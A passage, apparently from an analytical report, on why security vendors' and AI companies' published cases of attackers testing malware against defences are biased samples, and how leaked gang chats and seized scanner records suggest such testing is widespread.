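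Vendors also decide which of the 50 to write about. Unit 42 described a failed attempt against its own company's product. Huntress called its attacker's mistake a "blunder", and Sophos ended its account with a list of the protections it sells. A vendor would have much less reason to publish a case in which a customer had worked out how to defeat its product, and might not know about it. The AI companies' disclosures have the same bias, since they describe accounts that the companies found and banned.

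Leaks and seized records can reveal testing that vendors didn't notice. Conti's and Black Basta's chats show that both gangs tested routinely, and AVCheck's database covers customers whether or not any antivirus company had heard of them. Two large gangs may not be typical, and the most careful attackers probably never rented a scanner from strangers. Even so, these sources make it unlikely that the few testers vendors have caught were the only ones.
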